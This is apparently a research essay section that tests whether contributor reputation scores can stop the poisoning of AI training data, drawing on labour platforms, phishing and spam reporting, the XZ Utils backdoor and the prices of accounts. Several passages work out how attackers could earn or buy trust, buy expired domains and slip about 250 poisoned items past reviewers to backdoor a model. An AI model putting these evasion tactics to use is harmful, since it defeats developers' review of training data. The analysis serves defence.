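If a platform used Furukawa and Oprea's language-model judge as its only feedback, a newcomer who sent 100 poisoned items would collect about 96 good reports and four bad ones, for a Beta score of 0.95. An honest newcomer would end up with nearly the same score. The attacker would not need to do honest work first, because the poisoned items would earn a good score.

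Kumar and Sahaym work out a similar limit for a Beta score attached to each source of documents, in which bad reports fade more slowly than good ones. If the starting assumption is that 34% of the material is poisoned, a source with the best possible record loses its advantage over a newcomer after 19 recognised poisoned documents in a row. If the starting assumption is 5%, it loses that advantage after three. These figures come from a simulation with preset detection results and count only documents recognised as poisoned.

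With the 34% assumption, a source keeps some advantage indefinitely if fewer than 11.5% of its documents get a bad verdict. The judge detects 4.1% of poison, so a source could send nothing but poison and stay under that limit. With the 5% assumption, the limit drops to 1.3%, and that source would lose its advantage. But honest sources would lose theirs too, because the judge wrongly flags 4.6% of honest examples.

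## What deployed reputation systems have shown

Online platforms have scored their users for more than 20 years. Most of the evidence on these scores comes from freelance work, marketplaces and security reporting, not AI training. It shows how people give feedback in practice and how attackers can earn or buy a good record.

### Approval ratings for paid work

On Mechanical Turk, whoever posts a task can approve or reject each submission. A rejected worker isn't paid for the submission, and their approval rating, the share of their past submissions that were approved, goes down. The poster can restrict a task to workers above a chosen rating, 95% by default, and can also require a minimum number of completed tasks.

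An experiment with 694 workers suggests that this threshold works well for filtering out careless workers. Most of the workers took a survey with three attention checks, which anyone can pass by reading the question. One asked whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television. Only 2.6% of workers above the threshold failed at least one check, compared with 33.9% of those below it. Workers above the threshold also gave more consistent answers to questions about the same trait. Adding the checks did not improve these workers' data, so the rating made these gold items unnecessary.

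A follow-up found that the best data came from highly rated workers who had completed more than 500 tasks. It also recruited 537 workers with high ratings in less than two days, but only 30 with ratings below 90% in ten days, despite offering higher pay. Workers with low ratings may have left the platform, or task posters may rarely reject work. If rejections are rare, a 95% threshold excludes few people.

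Both experiments took place before chatbots were common. A chatbot would pass all three attention checks, so a high rating is now weaker evidence that a person did the work.

A rating also depends on someone checking the work. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, relays an Inc. magazine report on a Scale AI programme that was supposed to employ experts to train Google's AI. According to internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024, contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and chatbot text. Former contractors told Inc. that many of these people still got paid because there were too few staff to catch them. Some whom the company did catch came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before any data reached customers.

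The report doesn't give the share of bad items, so readers can't tell from it how well any score performed. But approving spam would have raised a spammer's score, and a contributor with a bad score would have erased it by returning under a new identity.

According to Landymore, Scale AI's memos and guidelines also called for rejecting or removing contributors from particular countries, including Kenya and Egypt. This amounts to giving everyone in a country the same score. It penalises honest workers there, and dishonest ones can evade it by using a VPN or renting an account from somewhere else.

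Attackers may also be able to learn what reviewers look for. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports on a Business Insider investigation of 85 project documents. Scale AI had kept instructions for client projects in public Google Docs, which anyone with the link could read and, in some cases, edit.

### Why ratings rise

Even when people check the work, they may be reluctant to report that it was bad. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online labour market where employers rate freelancers from one to five stars. The share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces.

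Some of the increase could reflect better work. To find out how much, Filippas and colleagues used a second rating that the platform had asked employers to give, which neither the freelancer nor future employers could see. Over ten months, these private ratings fell while the public ratings for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public.

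Written reviews also suggest that standards fell. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. Filippas and colleagues compared the text of reviews with the stars and estimate that inflation caused more than half of the increase in ratings.

The platform later began to publish averages of the private ratings, grouped so that freelancers usually could not tell who had given which rating. This made retaliation difficult, but the private ratings still began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written reviews changed little. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers inflate ratings partly because they don't want to harm a freelancer's prospects.

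This matters for contributor scores because bad feedback can put a contributor below the admission threshold. Between 2014 and 2016, only about 3.8% of employers' public ratings of freelancers were three stars or lower. If a platform counted those as bad reports and the rest as good, the average Beta score after many jobs would be about 0.96. The detection rate would also be low for work that employers knew was bad, because more than a quarter of employers who would never rehire the freelancer would have filed a good report.

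Ratings should inflate less when a developer pays reviewers who never deal with the contributor. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation in impersonal settings, such as product reviews on Amazon. A developer could also keep the verdicts secret, although contributors would notice if they weren't paid for rejected work.

Inflated ratings can still be informative. On eBay, the median seller has 100% positive feedback, and nine out of ten sellers have at least 98.2%. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, calibrated a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were still enough to predict a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time.

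A threshold of 0.9 would admit almost every established eBay seller, so an operator would have to set the threshold relative to other sellers' scores. But even a threshold that separates good sellers from bad ones after 25 sales would not stop a good seller who starts cheating later.

### Volunteers who report phishing

People who report phishing or spam resemble data labellers more than eBay sellers do, because their judgements feed into automatic filters. PhishTank, for example, is a public list of phishing websites, which imitate banks and other companies to steal personal information. Volunteers submit suspicious addresses and vote on whether other people's submissions are phishing. Moore and Clayton examined about 200,000 submissions from February to September 2007 in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*. PhishTank's developers told them that votes from more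 accurate users counted for more.

More experienced submitters were more accurate. Voters rejected 44% of the addresses from people who submitted only one, 17% from people who submitted between 11 and 100, and 1.2% from the most active submitters. Users with fewer than 100 submissions supplied less than 7% of the addresses but 60% of the invalid ones. Ignoring these users would have reduced the share of invalid submissions from 3% to about 1.3%.

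A limit on each user's error rate would have excluded many more people. Moore and Clayton calculate that ignoring everyone with more than 5% invalid submissions would have excluded 1,343 users, or 44% of all submitters, and discarded 8,433 valid reports, about 5% of the phishing addresses. A limit on the number of errors would have been even worse, because the user with the most invalid submissions, 578, was also the most active, with more than 93,000 submissions.

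These scores were much less useful against a deliberate attacker. About 97% of submissions were phishing, so an attacker who voted "phishing" every time would almost always be right. After 100 votes, the attacker would have a Beta score of about 0.96 without looking at any of the websites.

Attackers could also earn a good record without harming other criminals much. One gang's addresses made up 60% of submissions, mostly because it sent out huge numbers of variants of the same sites. These addresses followed such a recognisable pattern that a program could vote on them. Moore and Clayton describe this as a weakness but do not report seeing anyone exploit it.

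The same weakness could affect a data platform that scores its reviewers. If 95% of submissions are acceptable, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 95% of the time. One remedy is to score each reviewer separately on good and bad items. The blind voter in the PhishTank example would have seen about three legitimate sites in 100 votes and got all three wrong, for a Beta score of 0.2 on legitimate sites. Three items are too few for a reliable score, so the platform would need to add more test items of the rarer kind.

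PhishTank's voters made mistakes together. Moore and Clayton found that 161 users who voted mostly on disputed submissions had voted on the same submissions almost 90 times as often as chance would predict. The researchers think well-meaning people were probably making the same mistakes. Labellers who use the same chatbot have this problem too. PhishTank later reversed 42 decisions, 12 of which had been unanimous. Its voters had also classified eBay's main website as phishing.

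Voting on PhishTank was also slow, taking an average of 46 hours and a median of about 15 hours to verify a submission. A company that used its own employees took an average of eight seconds.

### Volunteers who report spam

Cloudmark, an email-security company, scores people who report spam. Prakash and O'Donnell described the system in 2005. Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, note that many of its details were unpublished, so outsiders could not tell how its design affected its performance. They designed a similar system and tested it on 30 days of reports from a large email provider, but not in live use.

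The system groups nearly identical messages and adds up the trust scores of the trusted users who reported them as spam. If the total is high enough, it treats the whole group as spam. A user's trust starts at 0 and changes as follows:

after a rewarded report: new trust = old trust + α × (1 − old trust)

after a wrong "not spam" report: new trust = old trust − β × old trust

Both α and β are between 0 and 1. A small α makes trust slow to earn, and a large β makes it quick to lose. A user can gain trust at most once per period, such as a day, but can lose it several times within the same period.

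Zheleva and colleagues use these formulas to calculate how long an attacker must wait for a new account to become trusted. With a threshold of 0.9, it takes at least 22 days if α = 0.1 and 230 days if α = 0.01. If the system requires a total trust of 10 before it blocks a message, the attacker needs 12 accounts at the threshold, which can all build trust at the same time.

The attacker may even build trust faster than honest users. In the experiments on real data, the system rewarded only the first person to report each spam message. About 10,000 people a day reported roughly 800 groups of confirmed spam. With one reward per group, an average reporter would earn one about every 12 days. Zheleva and colleagues point out that a spammer who reports their own messages can be first every day, and they suggest rewarding a random selection of early reporters instead.

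Under the rules, users lose trust for reporting spam as legitimate but not for reporting legitimate mail as spam, so someone who reports everything as spam might never lose trust. Zheleva and colleagues argue that this would not help spammers deliver their own messages, but it could send mail from lists people had joined to the spam folder.

The real reports came from a setting where nobody was trying to game the system, so the researchers tested attacks on artificial data. They report that damage can stay within reasonable limits unless the attacker controls most of the provider's accounts. This result is encouraging for a filter that combines many people's reports on the same message, but a piece of training data often has only one author and one reviewer.

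### Edits and notes

Ordinary editing on Wikipedia produces feedback about contributors without extra work. In 2007, Adler and de Alfaro proposed raising an author's reputation when later editors keep the author's changes and lowering it when they undo them. They found that changes by authors with low reputations were more likely to be poor. This method depends on people rereading and revising the same page. Contributors to a training set rarely revise each other's work, so a poisoned item could survive because nobody looked at it again.

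Community Notes, which lets volunteers add context to posts on X, guards against groups that vote together. Its basic rule is to show a note publicly only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. An attacker with many similar accounts would fail this test, but a patient one could first give the accounts opposing voting records. The rule also has no obvious equivalent for mathematics questions or translations, where reviewers have no lasting disagreements.

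### Two attackers who earned trust first

In an early case of a patient attack, eBay sellers first earned good ratings and then tried to sell a fake painting. According to Jøsang and Ismail, the sale fell through just before purchase because the buyer became suspicious. They describe reputation as an asset that a fraudster can cash in through one valuable transaction.

A longer attack targeted XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. The target was software rather than training data, but the attacker similarly had to get contributions past a reviewer. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first patch in October 2021. In 2022, other accounts, which may have belonged to the same party, complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer to share control. By 2023, Jia Tan was approving changes and publishing new versions.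 In February 2024, after hundreds of accepted changes, Jia Tan published a version containing a backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on many Linux servers.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor by accident. He noticed that remote logins on a test system took about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to XZ Utils, and published his findings on 29 March 2024. The affected versions had mainly reached test and early-release editions of Linux.

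Jia Tan would have had a high Beta score based on accepted changes. That good record also gave the attacker the power to approve changes without a reviewer, which reduced the attacker's chance of being detected at the review stage to almost zero. A data platform takes the same risk when it promotes its best contributors to reviewers. PhishTank did something similar when it invited many of its most active voters to become moderators. Its 25 moderators cast 74% of all votes.

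The discovery depended on a symptom that appeared during ordinary use, and a backdoored model may not have one. But once Freund raised the alarm, other developers could examine everything Jia Tan had contributed. Developers could do the same with training data that is traceable to its contributors.

### Websites and accounts that change hands

An attacker can also take over a source that already has a good record. Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so each developer downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the dataset was compiled. If a domain has expired by then, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses.

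In 2023, Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 worth of expired domains would have been enough to control 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. By comparison, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, although language models and models trained on images may not be equally vulnerable.

A reputation score attached to the domain name would have passed to the buyer. A better defence is for the list's publisher to include a hash of each image, a short code computed from the file, so that the developer can discard any image that no longer matches its hash. This check also removes images that a website has harmlessly resized, and it cannot detect images that were already poisoned when the publisher made the list.

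Hashes do not help with new contributions from a bought account. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) notes that buying an old account with a believable history defeats checks based on account age and posting rate. It suggests looking for a sudden change in behaviour, such as six years of hobby posts followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages, but does not test this.

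A data platform could look for similar changes in working hours, writing style or subject. Some honest contributors would also trigger the check, for example after moving to another country or starting a new project. An account buyer who continued the previous owner's kind of work might not trigger it.

### What a trusted account costs

New accounts are cheap. Many platforms ask new users to enter a code sent to a phone number, and vendors sell access to numbers for this purpose. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduces an index of these prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, access cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

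Buying an established account costs much more than verifying a new one, as the table shows. In *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024) collected 38,253 advertisements from 11 marketplaces between February and June 2024 and found a median asking price of $157.

| Platform | Verifying a new account (average) | Buying an existing account (median asking price) |
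|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $0.08 (figure for Meta) | $14 |
| X | $0.10 | $17 |
| Instagram | $0.10 | $298 |
| TikTok | $0.11 | $755 |

The difference roughly measures what buyers will pay for an account's history and audience. More than 70% of the accounts whose profiles the researchers could examine were less than three and a half years old.

Asking prices can overstate what accounts sell for. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 accounts for sale on Fameswap, one of these marketplaces, at an average of about $14,400. A few sellers asked for more than a million dollars. The 1,590 completed sales with a published price averaged about $730. Verification prices can understate the cost of a working account. When the University of Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor, compared with over 90% with another.

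None of these prices are for accounts with a record of good training data. The closest evidence comes from AlgorithmWatch, whose reporters were offered access to an Indian Outlier account for $25 but did not buy it.

For a rough estimate of an attack's cost, suppose an account with 1,000 accepted items sells for $157, the median price of a social media account. If reviewers catch half of the poisoned items, each account can get about 124 of them accepted before its score falls below 0.9. Getting 250 poisoned items accepted would therefore take three accounts, costing $471. Even ten times that price would not deter a company or government that wanted to plant a backdoor.

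Instead of buying an account, a patient attacker on a paid platform could build a score through honest work and earn money for it, so the attacker would mainly need time and skill. An attacker could also be paid to work on a rented account, using somebody else's reputation. When AlgorithmWatch advertised for people to work on an Outlier account in return for 40% of its earnings, six people in Kenya discussed the offer.

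Since no score can withstand unlimited Sybil accounts, a platform has to make accounts harder to get. Identity rules can make them more expensive. In the University of Cambridge figures, verifying an account costs an average of $4.93 in Japan, about 60 times the $0.08 in Russia, and the researchers attribute Japan's high prices to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. But $4.93 is still very little, and a check at sign-up establishes only who opened the account. One man told AlgorithmWatch that he prepared ten false accounts a day for work. He asked a reporter posing as a Spanish resident for personal details and a phone number so that he could open an account in that person's name and do the work himself.
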